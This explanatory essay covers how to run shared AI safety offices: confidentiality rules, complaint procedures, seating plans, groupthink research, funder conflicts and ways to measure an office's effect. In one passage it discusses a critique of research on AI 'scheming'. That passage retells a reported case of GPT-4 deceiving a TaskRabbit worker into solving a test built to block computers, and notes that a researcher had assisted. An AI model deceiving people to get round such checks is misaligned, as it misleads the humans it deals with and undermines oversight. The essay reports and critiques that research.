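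Residents of an office that allows guests can't assume that everyone they meet there has agreed to the same rules. Lightcone let members bring guests, and estimated that guests raised the number of people who came by the office by 30% to 50%. It also estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices in total, including guests and people who came to parties.

An operator should write down a few rules that people can remember:

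- Residents keep unreleased models, unpublished test results, security flaws and pending grant decisions out of shared rooms, unless the owner of the information has agreed to share it.
- Anyone may use an idea they hear at lunch, but they ask before repeating who said it or where that person works.
- Evaluators with access to unreleased models work behind a locked door, and keep their own whiteboard there.
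- Guests wear a visible badge, and the resident who invited them stays responsible for them.

Employees of competing companies need to avoid discussing pay, prices and commercial plans, since informally sharing this information can break competition law. Office rules don't replace a company's own confidentiality agreements, so the operator should ask each employer what its staff may discuss before those staff move in.

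Too much secrecy would defeat the purpose of sharing a building. Apollo lost useful criticism when it kept its interpretability research private. A team that can't discuss any of its work with its neighbours may be better off with a separate office nearby, as Apollo now has at LISA.

### Complaints, removal and conflicts of interest

Residents may also date, live together or depend on the same funder, so a dispute outside the office can affect their work. In the 2023 forum post *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous group that included two AI safety researchers criticised how Constellation handled such problems. Redwood still ran the office at the time. The group reported that five to ten people, including two or three Constellation members, felt that others saw them more as potential partners than as colleagues, both inside and outside the office. More than ten people, including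 five members, described pressure to conform or defer to others, for example in conversations at lunch. The group recommended both formal and informal ways to complain.

These reports are hard to check. The critics withheld details to protect their sources, acknowledged that they might be biased, and corrected the post to remove an incident that had not taken place at Constellation. Redwood disputed their claim that its leaders did not prioritize work culture or diversity. The post also describes the office under an earlier operator, so it can't show what Constellation is like now. Still, operators can see why a complaints procedure is necessary without settling what happened in 2023.

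In a shared office, the person who complains and the person they accuse often work for different organizations, so no single employer can investigate both. An independent researcher has no employer to ask for help. Only the operator can decide who may enter the building. LISA's *Membership overview* reserves the right to withdraw membership "in its complete discretion" from an organization, an individual, a programme participant or a single employee of a member organization. Because the operator can remove one employee, it doesn't have to punish a whole team for that person's conduct. Complete discretion also lets it act quickly if somebody is in danger. But a resident who knows only that the operator can remove anyone may be afraid to complain about the operator's friends.

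A fairer rule would let the operator suspend access at once but require a decision within, say, two weeks. Two people should investigate, and neither should be a friend, housemate, employer or funder of anyone involved. They should tell the accused enough about the complaint to answer it, give written reasons for the decision and allow one appeal to somebody outside the office. A vague anonymous warning shouldn't be enough to remove anyone, since a rival could invent one, but it should prompt the operator to ask questions. The operator should also help anyone who wants to go to the police and not try to settle a possible crime by itself.

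Hubs need rules on conflicts of interest even when nobody has behaved badly. The 2023 critique reported that some of Redwood's leaders and board members had personal ties to grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, which was Redwood's main funder and also paid for some of its own staff to work at Constellation. A grantmaker who eats with applicants every week may find it harder to reject them. Grantmakers who work in a hub could let a colleague who doesn't work there make the final decision on any application from a close friend, partner or housemate. Office managers should also step aside when someone that close to them applies for a desk or is the subject of a complaint.

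### A seating plan for 40 people

Suppose the operator of a single-floor hub has to seat six groups for a year. The floor has a kitchen in the middle, a lockable room with eight desks, and a north room and a south room with 16 desks each.

| Group | People | January to June | July to December | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 8 | Locked room | Locked room | They test unreleased models |
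| Interpretability team | 9 | North | North | Moving the largest team would disrupt the most work |
| Policy team | 7 | South | South | It makes many calls and needs the booths beside this room |
| Training organization | 5 | South | North | It trains people for both teams, so it spends half the year beside each |
| Independent researchers | 5 | Three north, two south | Two north, three south | Each sits near a team but is never the only independent in the room |
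| Visitors, replaced each quarter | 6 | Four north, two south | Six south | The operator invites mostly technical visitors first, then mostly policy visitors |

The 34 residents, not counting visitors, form 456 pairs of people from different groups. Between January and June, 86 of these pairs share a room. In July the training organization moves north and one independent researcher moves south, which puts another 62 pairs in the same room. By December, 148 pairs (32%) have shared a room, although only six residents have had to move. The visitors don't have to move because one set leaves at the end of June and another arrives in July.

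Another 308 pairs never share a room, and 208 of them include an evaluator, so the evaluators have to meet everybody else mainly at lunch. Once a week, the operator seats people at five tables of eight, with at least one person from each group at every table. If all 40 people come, this brings together 130 of the 660 pairs from different groups, counting visitors. Covering every pair would take at least six weeks, even if no pair met twice. The operator could assign tables for the first six weeks of the year and for two weeks whenever new visitors arrive, and let people sit where they like the rest of the time.

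A large whiteboard goes in the corridor by the kitchen, where people from all three rooms will pass it. The evaluators have a smaller one behind their locked door. Each week, a different group gives a short talk after lunch, so each group speaks about every six weeks. Before each visitor arrives, the operator assigns a resident to review the visitor's work.

The July move is the riskiest part of the plan because the training organization may disturb an interpretability team that is used to quiet. The operator should ask both groups in June and offer them a two-week trial. If the noise is a problem, the trainers can return to the south room and the interpretability team can join them for lunch on Thursdays.

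## Guarding against insularity and groupthink

The lunches and introductions that help residents find collaborators can also lead them to think alike. Insularity is a community's habit of exchanging ideas, jobs and criticism mostly among its own members. Groupthink occurs when a close group agrees too early because its members suppress opposing views or never encounter them. An insular community doesn't necessarily suffer from groupthink, since its members may argue fiercely with one another while ignoring outsiders.

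Researchers may agree because good evidence has convinced each of them, so agreement alone doesn't prove insularity or groupthink. Suppose ten residents believe that a method works, each judges such questions correctly 60% of the time, and the method was equally likely beforehand to work or fail. If all ten tested it separately, the odds that it works are about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the tenth power). If nine of them simply accepted the tenth person's judgement, the odds are only 3 to 2. A visitor who only counted opinions couldn't tell these cases apart. Anyone who wants to rely on a hub's consensus should therefore ask residents how they came to believe it and what would change their minds.

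### Janis's theory

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale University, popularized the idea of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He studied decisions by American leaders, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and asked why able advisers had approved such bad plans. He concluded that members of a close group can come to value unanimity more than a realistic look at the alternatives. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement, press dissenters to give way and shield the leader from unwelcome information. Janis thought this was most likely when a group was under stress, had little outside advice, had no set way of comparing options, and had a leader who stated a preference early.

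Some of this could describe a hub where people believe they have only a few years to prevent a catastrophe. But experiments support only parts of the theory. In 1977, Matie Flowers gave 40 four-person teams a problem to solve. She had trained some leaders to encourage discussion and others to push their own view. Teams with pushy leaders suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. A team's closeness made no clear difference, although it was central to Janis's theory. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the theory as a whole. Much of the evidence came from case studies of decisions already known to have failed.

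An operator should therefore worry less about friendships among residents than about senior people who announce their conclusions before anyone else has spoken.

### How a group can give up on the better method

Researchers can settle on the wrong answer too early even if nobody feels pressure to conform. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

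Several medical researchers choose between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each starts with a belief p, the probability that the new treatment is better. In every round, researchers whose p is above 0.5 test the new treatment and the rest use the old one. They look at their own results and those of the people they are connected to, then update their beliefs with Bayes' rule:

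p′ = p·g / (p·g + (1 − p)·b)

Here p′ is the updated belief, g is the chance of seeing that result if the new treatment is better, and b is the chance of seeing it if the new treatment is worse. Using the old treatment gives no information about the new one. If everyone's belief falls below 0.5, the group stops testing the new treatment and can never discover its mistake.

In Zollman's example, four researchers, A, B, C and D, start with the beliefs in the table. The new treatment is better, but C and D, the only two who test it, both get disappointing results. Each result had a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse. The last column adds a variation in which C and D each exchange results with A and B but not with each other, so the four form a ring.

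| Researcher | Starting belief | After one round, everyone connected | After one round, in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Suppose the new treatment is better, and each test of it has a 60% chance of a good result and a 40% chance of a bad one. When everyone is connected, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that all four give up on it in the first round. In the ring, D hasn't heard about C's bad result and keeps testing, which gives the others a chance to learn that they were wrong. By the end of the second round, the connected group will have abandoned the better treatment about 25% of the time, and the ring about 7%.

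Zollman ran 10,000 simulations of each network he studied. Groups connected in a ring found the better treatment more often than fully connected groups, but took longer. Among networks of six people, four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one would have split the group. In a fully connected group, everyone saw unlucky results at once. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, a fully connected group of six was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to stop testing it in the next round.

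Other models have produced similar results. In *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), simulated groups occasionally agreed on the wrong answer, but only when everyone was connected and the problem was hard. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) identifies a different drawback of contact. People who can watch others' experiments have less reason to run their own, so a well-connected community spreads existing knowledge faster but produces less new knowledge.

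### When less contact helps

Zollman's result depends on the question being very hard. He gave the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher treated 1,000 patients per round. About 46% of batches that size would show fewer than 500 successes for the new treatment, wrongly suggesting that it is worse than the old one.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with easier questions. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time. It vanished at 52.5%, when only about 5% of batches would show fewer than 500 successes. The advantage grew with smaller batches and shrank with larger groups. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, the fully connected group still found the better treatment 99.1% of the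 time, in an average of 20 rounds, while the ring always found it but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

Less contact therefore helps in this model only when there are few researchers, each has little data, and the options are hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better to have some researchers keep testing the less popular option, or to require more data before the community drops one. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing contact a "robustly poor recommendation" in a preprint, but the abstract of the published version is milder. Connected groups even did better in another model they cite, where some participants try to sway everyone towards a favoured answer. Zollman (2025) now says there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

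Some questions in AI safety probably meet the conditions for Zollman's effect, because only a few teams work on them and nobody can yet tell clearly whether a method works. But those teams post their results online, so putting them in separate buildings wouldn't restrict communication the way the model's ring network does. The model gives a hub more reason to keep at least one team working on each serious alternative than to have residents talk less.

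### Evidence from real research and real people

A study of biomedical research suggests that independence matters outside the models too. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the expression of a human gene (how actively cells use it) with a large set of experiments performed by robots. The robots' results matched the direction of 55.6% of the claims, compared with 50.3% expected by chance.

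The comparison between communities used 2,493 claims that appeared in several papers and concerned effects that were consistent across the robots' experiments. Claims were more likely to hold up if they came from teams with no authors in common or were tested by different methods. The odds that a claim would hold up were 6.3 times as high for the most independent teams as for the least independent. If claims from the least independent teams had an even chance of holding up, claims from the most independent teams would have an 86% chance. Communities where a few authors contributed to many of the papers and used similar methods produced less reliable claims.

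Danchev and colleagues also found that papers with authors in common agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers from separate teams, even though claims from people who had worked together were less reliable.

Independence may not have caused all of this difference, since separate teams may be drawn to claims that already look solid. The study also measured shared authors and methods, not shared buildings, so two teams that eat lunch together but collect their own data in different ways would still count as fairly independent.

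Better evidence on the timing of contact comes from a 2018 experiment by Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer. They asked groups of three people to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and randomly assigned the members of each group to see one another's routes constantly, from time to time or never. Groups with no contact often found the best route, but their average route was poor. Constant contact improved the average but made groups less likely to find the best route, because people copied decent routes and explored less. Groups with intermittent contact did well on both measures, and their routes improved most when members saw others' work after a period apart.

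Random assignment makes it credible that the timing caused these differences. But the puzzle was short and had a known best answer, whereas a safety team may spend months deciding whether it has asked the right question. An operator could reasonably use the result to plan when teams share their work, but not to predict how much that work will improve.

### The case that AI safety is insular

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article in Transformer, makes the broadest case against the field. It argues that because funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings in a small number of cities, they can mistake groupthink for truth and let a few ideas dominate. Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the organizations the article discusses. Because this funding gives Transformer a reason to go easy on funders, it is not much of a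 reason to discount the article's criticism of them.

The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field concerned with how computers handle text, complained that newcomers reinvented existing methods because they paid little attention to mainstream venues. That complaint is easier to check than Hendrycks's, since anyone can compare new papers with older ones, but Transformer gives no figure for how often methods are reinvented.

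David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why AI safety researchers outside academia often don't publish in traditional venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A researcher in a full hub could easily come to believe this.

The Transformer article relies on interviews and examples, and doesn't test whether AI safety researchers hold a narrower range of views than scientists in other small fields. Much of it concerns AI companies, publishing and grants, so it is weak evidence about the effect of offices.

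*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a more detailed criticism of research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly and strategically pursue goals that people don't want them to have. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers hadn't worked out how often she might produce such combinations by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs.

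Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a test designed to block computers. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they discussed had been formally peer reviewed.

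"Lessons from a Chimp", a 2025 critique of research on AI scheming, notes that a small set of overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community" wrote most of the papers, and warns of groupthink. It documents the problems with the studies' methods well but doesn't test whether groupthink caused them. A researcher working alone can also rely on anecdotes or see what they hope to see. The criticism applies to the studies available in mid-2025, and the paper accepts that AI systems may be scheming. Transformer quotes the paper's warning, so the two aren't separate evidence of groupthink.

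When Lightcone closed its offices, it published messages in which Oliver Habryka wrote that many people in AI alignment found it hard to think clearly in their social environment. Many of them had told him they thought better after leaving Berkeley or distancing themselves from the core of the community. He said he didn't know whether evidence supported this. People who feel better after leaving are probably more likely to mention it, and a change of scene might help anyone for a while.

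Habryka himself also worried about being excluded from an important inner circle. He thought this kind of anxiety had become much worse as Lightcone and Constellation appeared and brought more money and status to the community. This is only one person's experience, but Habryka ran one of the offices and considered himself well connected, so people with fewer connections may well have felt worse. Such anxiety could lead people to hide their doubts, as Janis described, though Habryka didn't identify any research that it changed.

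He gave more direct evidence that some people tried to suppress opposing views. Several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors with moderation. One topic was whether OpenAI took AI alignment seriously. None of them had first argued against the post in a comment. But LessWrong is an online forum, so this could have happened without any office.

### Funders who work beside their grantees

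The anonymous group that criticised Redwood in 2023 was particularly concerned about Redwood's ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had staff at Constellation and one of its chief executives on Redwood's board. It had also given Redwood about $20 million in two grants, roughly a third of it for Constellation. The group feared that these ties prevented the funder from judging Redwood impartially.

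The ties existed, but the group didn't show that they changed a grant decision. Open Philanthropy may have supported Redwood generously because its staff knew the work well and thought it promising. To find out whether the ties influenced grants, somebody would have to compare Open Philanthropy's decisions about residents with its decisions about equally good applicants elsewhere.

Sharing a building can also reduce a grantee's reason to publish. A university laboratory usually has to publish its work to win another grant. The group argued that Redwood, by contrast, had little need to write up its research for its main funder, whose staff already knew its plans through personal contact. Redwood left many internal projects unpublished, which made it hard for outsiders to check whether the money had been well spent.

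The group blamed the failure of one of Redwood's projects on poor contact with outside experts. Redwood had tried to build a language model that would almost never describe injuries by training it on examples designed to make it fail. The group wrote that academics had spent nearly a decade on similar defences with little success, and that consulting them could have saved time and money. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that any ambitious project looks obviously doomed after it fails. The group then clarified that it objected to how Redwood had carried out the project, not to its choice of problem. Steinhardt's point is good, but asking outside experts before starting would have taken little time or money, even if Redwood had then ignored their advice.

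Steinhardt complained that Open Philanthropy had failed to fund some excellent academics because of a bias against academia. A grantmaker there replied that she hadn't rejected the people he suggested but had been too busy to contact them, partly because she was handling applications from people who had lost funding when FTX collapsed. Her explanation is believable, and it suggests how proximity could affect who gets funded without any favouritism. A busy grantmaker who eats lunch at a hub meets its residents without having to set aside time, as she would for a stranger in another city.

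### What the building itself adds

Defenders of close communities argue that a small field needs trust and speed. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years elsewhere. These are good reasons to share results before peer review, but an outside expert can comment on a draft within a week or two.

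Hubs also let outsiders in. Constellation brings in new Visiting Fellows each quarter, and Habryka later described Lighthaven as "a lot less insular" than the Lightcone Offices because it hosts large events with people from neighbouring communities, though as an operator he was judging his own venue. Guests at a weekend conference may also hear many of the hosts' ideas but have little chance to change them.

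Open disagreement is some evidence against groupthink. Habryka criticised the community he had helped build, and Summerfield and colleagues work for an institute that has hired at least one former Astra fellow. But the people who criticised Redwood stayed anonymous, which suggests that they feared repercussions. People can also argue for years within narrow limits without questioning an assumption they share. Habryka's colleague Ben Pace was irritated that discussions often treated alignment as a choice between the views of two researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

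The strongest reply is that the same ties would exist without shared offices. METR began as a project of another safety nonprofit and has hired people from AI companies and from organizations linked to effective altruism. A small group of donors funds several training programmes, and many researchers live together, date each other or meet on LessWrong. A fair comparison is therefore between a community with an office and the same community meeting in homes, at parties and online.

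A shared office brings researchers into more frequent contact, so they may hear a respected person's opinion several times before anyone tests it. It also makes membership visible through who has a keycard, and it can let grantmakers see some applicants every day but not others. However, a small nonprofit in its own office might talk to fewer people than it would at a hub with 25 organizations.

The only direct comparison between buildings comes from the critics of Redwood, who thought people felt more pressure to conform at Constellation than at the Lightcone Offices or Open Philanthropy's own offices. They based this on conversations with about ten people, and one reader objected that every organization expects its members to behave in certain ways. An office probably strengthens ties that already exist, but nobody has measured by how much. That uncertainty is a better reason to take easy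 precautions than to close a useful office.

### Precautions worth taking

Outside review is the most promising precaution because it can catch a mistake that everyone in the building shares. Reviewers should know the relevant methods but not work at the hub or receive grants from its main funder. They would be most useful before a project starts, when a team can still change its plan easily. For research on scheming, a reviewer could ask what control condition would rule out a simpler explanation. Two reviews a year for each of 25 organizations, at $1,500 per review, would cost $75,000, half the cost of a researcher at $150,000. The operator should choose the reviewers, since a team may pick people who are likely to approve.

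Residents can also guard against deferring to a senior colleague. Before discussing whether a project is worth continuing, each person writes down their estimate of the probability that it will succeed, and their reason. Someone reads the answers out without names, and the most senior person speaks last. The exercise takes about ten minutes and addresses the one part of Janis's theory that Flowers's experiment clearly supported.

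Visitors from other fields can help if they feel free to disagree. A professor with a permanent job has less reason to be polite than a graduate student who hopes to be hired. An interpretability team could invite two researchers in natural language processing for a month and ask them to look for places where the team's work repeats older methods. Two visitors are less likely than one to give in to the majority. The operator should pay them, since criticism is hard work and they may gain little from it in their own field.

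Regularly replacing residents brings in new ideas, but it would also break up working partnerships and remove people who know why earlier projects failed. New arrivals may also defer to the people who stay. It would be better to protect a few residents who keep working on an unpopular approach, an idea that Rosenstock and colleagues' work supports. However, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that a model community could keep several approaches alive either by limiting information or by including people with extreme beliefs, but that a community with both never reached agreement. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) likewise argues that preserving diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. A funder could therefore support an unpopular approach for two years and agree at the start on what result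 would end it.

Time away from colleagues or from the hub is easy to try. Teams could spend two weeks working out their plans separately and then meet to criticise them, which would resemble the intermittent contact in Bernstein, Shore and Lazer's experiment. To test the claim that people think better away from Berkeley, a hub could send a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers to work elsewhere for a month, then ask outside reviewers to judge everyone's research proposals without knowing who had left. Twenty volunteers would be too few to detect a small difference, but they might be enough to detect one as large as people seemed to describe to Habryka.

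Having several hubs keeps researchers from depending on one operator, but it does less to prevent shared mistakes. LISA and FAR Labs, for example, are linked through LISA's board and have shared a funder, and their residents can read the same online forums. A new hub would add more independence if it had a different main funder and recruited from a nearby university or industry. A copy of an existing hub in another city would mostly spread the same ideas to more people.

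Grantmakers should normally work outside the hub. One who eats lunch there three days a week for 45 weeks a year has 135 lunches at the hub, while an applicant in another city may get a single video call. But a grantmaker who works elsewhere may miss what people would admit over lunch but not write in a report, such as that a project is going badly. Grantmakers could still hear some of this by visiting on one fixed day a month, and they could offer applicants elsewhere the same number of hours. A colleague who never visits could also score a sample of applications from both groups. If residents consistently scored higher with the grantmaker who knew them than with the colleague, the funder would have to work out whether familiarity had improved the grantmaker's judgement or biased it.

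## Measuring whether the office works

Lightcone knew how many keycard holders visited its offices each week in 2022. But according to messages it published, the offices' manager, Ben Pace, learned of several of their benefits only when he was about to announce their closure. He heard about them in interviews of about 45 minutes each with the leaders of three resident organizations and 13 other people. An operator who held such interviews every year could use the answers to improve the office while it was open.

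### What operators count

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keycard entries | Whether people come, and on which days | Whether they meet anyone or work better |
| Members | Demand at the current price | How often they come, and where they would work otherwise |
| Events | Whether talks and workshops draw people | Whether anyone used what they heard |
| Satisfaction | Whether current residents like the place | What people who left or never got in think |
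| Alumni jobs | Where residents went next | Whether they would have got there anyway |
| Papers by residents | What people produced while they had desks | Which papers the office caused or improved |

Even the simplest of these measures can mislead. Lightcone's keycard counts left out guests, so recorded entries could have risen just because some regular guests had received cards.

Testimonials are often about something other than the office. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praises a paper by two MATS scholars he mentored, who worked from LISA at the time, and says he is glad LISA could host them. He is well placed to judge the paper, but he doesn't say that LISA changed it, and he would presumably have mentored the two scholars wherever they worked.

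LISA's founders reported that residents had gone on to jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Safety Institute and various universities, but didn't say how many. Fox and colleagues wanted to keep top researchers at LISA, but they also counted a resident's move to a safety job in industry as a success. Both views are reasonable, but together they let LISA claim credit whether a good researcher stays or leaves. Their goal for the following two years was more demanding. They wanted some alumni to be people who would otherwise have had careers outside AI safety. LISA could test this by asking residents when they arrive what they would do without a desk there, since people asked years later may misremember how uncertain their plans were.

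### Strong residents, no effect

Suppose 100 researchers apply to an office with 40 places, and the operator admits the 40 with the best publication records. Those 40 were already writing three papers a year each, and the 60 it rejects were writing one each. If everyone publishes at the same rate over the next year, the office has added no papers, but the operator can truthfully report that its residents wrote 120 papers and were three times as productive as the people it turned away.

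Comparing residents' output with their own past output would expose the problem in this example, but it creates others. A newcomer who writes one paper in her first year and two in her second might have improved just as much at home. And if the operator picks people who have just had an unusually good year, many will return to their normal output after they arrive, and a harmless office will appear to have slowed them down.

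### Fairer comparisons

The operator can learn more from the applicants it nearly admitted. It could rank all 100 applicants, then compare those ranked 31 to 40, who got in, with those ranked 41 to 50, who didn't. The two groups should be similar, though the first would still be slightly stronger. It would be better to admit the top 30 outright and choose the last ten at random from the next 20. This would hardly weaken the admitted group, because the operator can barely tell those 20 apart. The result would apply only to applicants near the cutoff, and a famous researcher might gain much less from a desk.

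Rejected applicants have little reason to answer an operator's questions a year later, but payment may help. When Open Philanthropy offered $200 for a survey that took about three hours, 217 of the 242 people it invited completed it, although many of them already knew the funder or its advisers.

If everyone on a waiting list will eventually get a desk, the operator can draw lots for the order. Half might enter in January and half in July, so the second group serves as a comparison for six months. A delay is easier to defend to applicants than a permanent refusal. But laboratories at Jussieu took more than two years to show any increase in joint papers, so the operator would have to look for earlier signs, such as two people starting a project together.

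The operator can randomize seating without making anyone wait. It assigns rooms by lot, except for teams that must sit together, and later checks whether people in the same room began more joint projects than people in different rooms. This measures the effect of sitting close together, not of having an office. If roommates began no more joint projects, the building could still be useful because everyone meets at lunch.

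A fourth approach is to ask residents which specific contact changed a project, then check with the other person. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research gave an unusually good answer to a similar question. He thought he probably wouldn't have his job if he hadn't talked to Buck Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat. Before sharing Kaufman's version, an interviewer could ask Shlegeris how he came to know Kaufman and whether he would have hired him anyway. Emails and drafts from the time could settle disagreements about who suggested what.

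Both people can still be wrong about what would have happened otherwise, and friends may flatter each other. Even so, this is probably the best method for a small office, because a few well-checked cases are more informative than a long list of papers. Kaufman's case also shows why the interviewer should ask where people met. The two men met at a retreat, but an office that later housed them both could easily have claimed the credit.

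### How many people a study needs

Suppose 20% of researchers without a desk start a new collaboration within a year, and an office raises this to 35%. That is a 75% relative increase, the same as in the Harvard experiment. The study should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. It should also use the usual 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference if the office did nothing.

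Let each group contain n people. If the office had no effect, both groups would share a rate of about 27.5%, the average of the two. The difference between them would still vary by chance, with a standard error (its typical size) of:

√(2 × 0.275 × 0.725 / n) = 0.631 / √n

At the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 1.238 / √n.

Now suppose the true rates are 20% and 35%. The observed difference will vary around 0.15, with a standard error of:

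√((0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / n) = 0.622 / √n

For an 80% chance of passing the threshold, 0.15 has to be 0.84 of these standard errors above it, and 0.84 × 0.622 is about 0.524. So:

0.15 = (1.238 + 0.524) / √n

This gives √n = 11.75 and n = 138 people in each group, or 276 altogether.

A 40-person office is far too small to detect the effect reliably. Comparing 20 people admitted by lottery with 20 still on the waiting list would give it less than a one in five chance of detecting the effect. Comparing all 40 residents with 40 similar outsiders would raise the chance to about one in three. Adding more outsiders helps only up to a point, because even if the operator knew the outside rate exactly, 40 residents would give it less than a two in three chance.

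A small study that finds a significant effect will probably overestimate it. If four of the 20 people on the waiting list started a collaboration, ten of the 20 residents would have to do so for the difference to be statistically significant. That is a gap of 30 percentage points, twice the true effect. An operator that published only its significant results would therefore mislead funders, even if it reported them accurately.

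Seven offices that each contributed 20 residents and 20 people on a waiting list would have 140 in each group. All seven would need the same lottery and the same definition of a new collaboration, for example five days' work on one project by two people from different organizations who had never worked together. Someone independent should collect the answers, compare the groups within each office before combining the results, and publish the findings whatever they are. The offices would also have to agree to share personal data about applicants, which may be harder than agreeing on the statistics.

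The figure of 138 also assumes that each person's result is independent of everyone else's, but a collaboration involves at least two people. If both are usually in the same group, the results come in pairs and the study could need up to twice as many people. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 20% to 25%, would require about 1,100 people in each group, which is probably not feasible in this field.

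Constellation has enough people to run a large study of seating by itself. It could also choose among new applicants by lottery over several years, though the results would be of little use in judging an office of 40 people.

### How funders have measured influence on careers

The largest funder has mostly relied on asking people what influenced them. Its survey in late 2020 covered people working on, or interested in, problems it considered important for the long-term future, including risks from advanced AI. Respondents first listed what had most increased the good they expected to do, such as a parent or a job, and chose the four most important items. They then rated 34 named organizations, written works and discussion forums. An influence scored ten points if it had "helped a lot" and minus ten if it had hindered someone a lot, while weaker answers counted for three points or one.

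Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose influences from its list, but 13th or 15th when they named their own. In a closely checked sample of 50 people, about a fifth contradicted themselves by choosing another item on the list over something they had earlier called one of the most important influences in their lives. Eli Rose, the grantmaker who wrote up the results, suspected that when people are asked whether an organization helped them, they sometimes answer whether they like it. An office manager who asks researchers "Did the office help your research?" may get the same kind of answer.

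Rose acknowledged other problems. The funder could see who had written each answer, and some of the advisers who chose the respondents worked at organizations in the survey. Advisers also weighted each person by the expected value of their career. OpenAI ranked much higher with these weights because its employees tended to be weighted heavily and to credit their employer. Rose adds in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the samples were small, that the analysis included no significance tests, and that most of the effects probably dated from 2015 to 2018. The survey also captured mainly success stories, since people who had turned away from the field were unlikely to be invited.

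When respondents named their own influences, about 30% of the credit that Rose could categorize went to specific people and 40% to organizations. Someone who met a mentor at an office might name only the mentor, so a survey can understate an office's effect as well as overstate it.

The funder ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organization funded by Bergal's team among their top four influences. University groups were the most common, named by 82 of 329 people. No shared office appears by name in the published list, which covers influences named by five or more people. Fifteen people named Lightcone, but 12 of those answers were for LessWrong.

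This is weak evidence against offices, because the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, before FAR Labs and LISA opened. The survey also provides only weak support for the funder's other programmes. Bergal acknowledges that some respondents came through the organizations being studied, and that a survey from the funder may have primed them to think of its grantees. Bergal's team tries to correct for this when it uses the data. The team also gave away more than $150 million in 2025 for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the results.

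### A one-page yearly review

An operator could fit the useful measurements on one page, with a few harms alongside the benefits.

| Item | What to record each year |
|---|---|
| Use | Average daily attendance, and the cost per regular user |
| Changed work | Contacts that both people say changed a project, with a sentence on each |
| Comparison | What newly admitted people and those just below the line did next |
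| Lost focus | Hours of uninterrupted work on office days and home days |
| Departures | Everyone who left, and the reason they gave an outside interviewer |
| Excluded people | Applicants refused, the reasons, and any refusals that now look mistaken |
| Abandoned ideas | Projects that residents dropped or avoided because of colleagues' opinions |
| Decision | What the operator will change, and what result next year would reverse it |

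Someone who doesn't work for the operator or its main funder should do the interviews. Interviewing ten randomly chosen residents for 45 minutes each would take less than eight hours. The interviewer should also talk to a few former residents and rejected applicants. In the 2020 survey, negative answers made up less than 10% of the points for nearly all the influences, but people whom those influences had driven away were mostly missing from the sample.

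People may also hold back criticism they can't prove. Open Philanthropy told its respondents that even weak negative impressions were useful, and an interviewer could say the same. The interviewer should start with an open question, such as what most changed the researcher's work that year, and mention the office only afterwards.

To measure lost focus, volunteers could toss a coin on several mornings to decide whether to work at home or in the office, and record how many uninterrupted hours they worked each day. If they chose for themselves, they would probably stay at home on days when their work needed the most concentration, and the office would look worse than it is.

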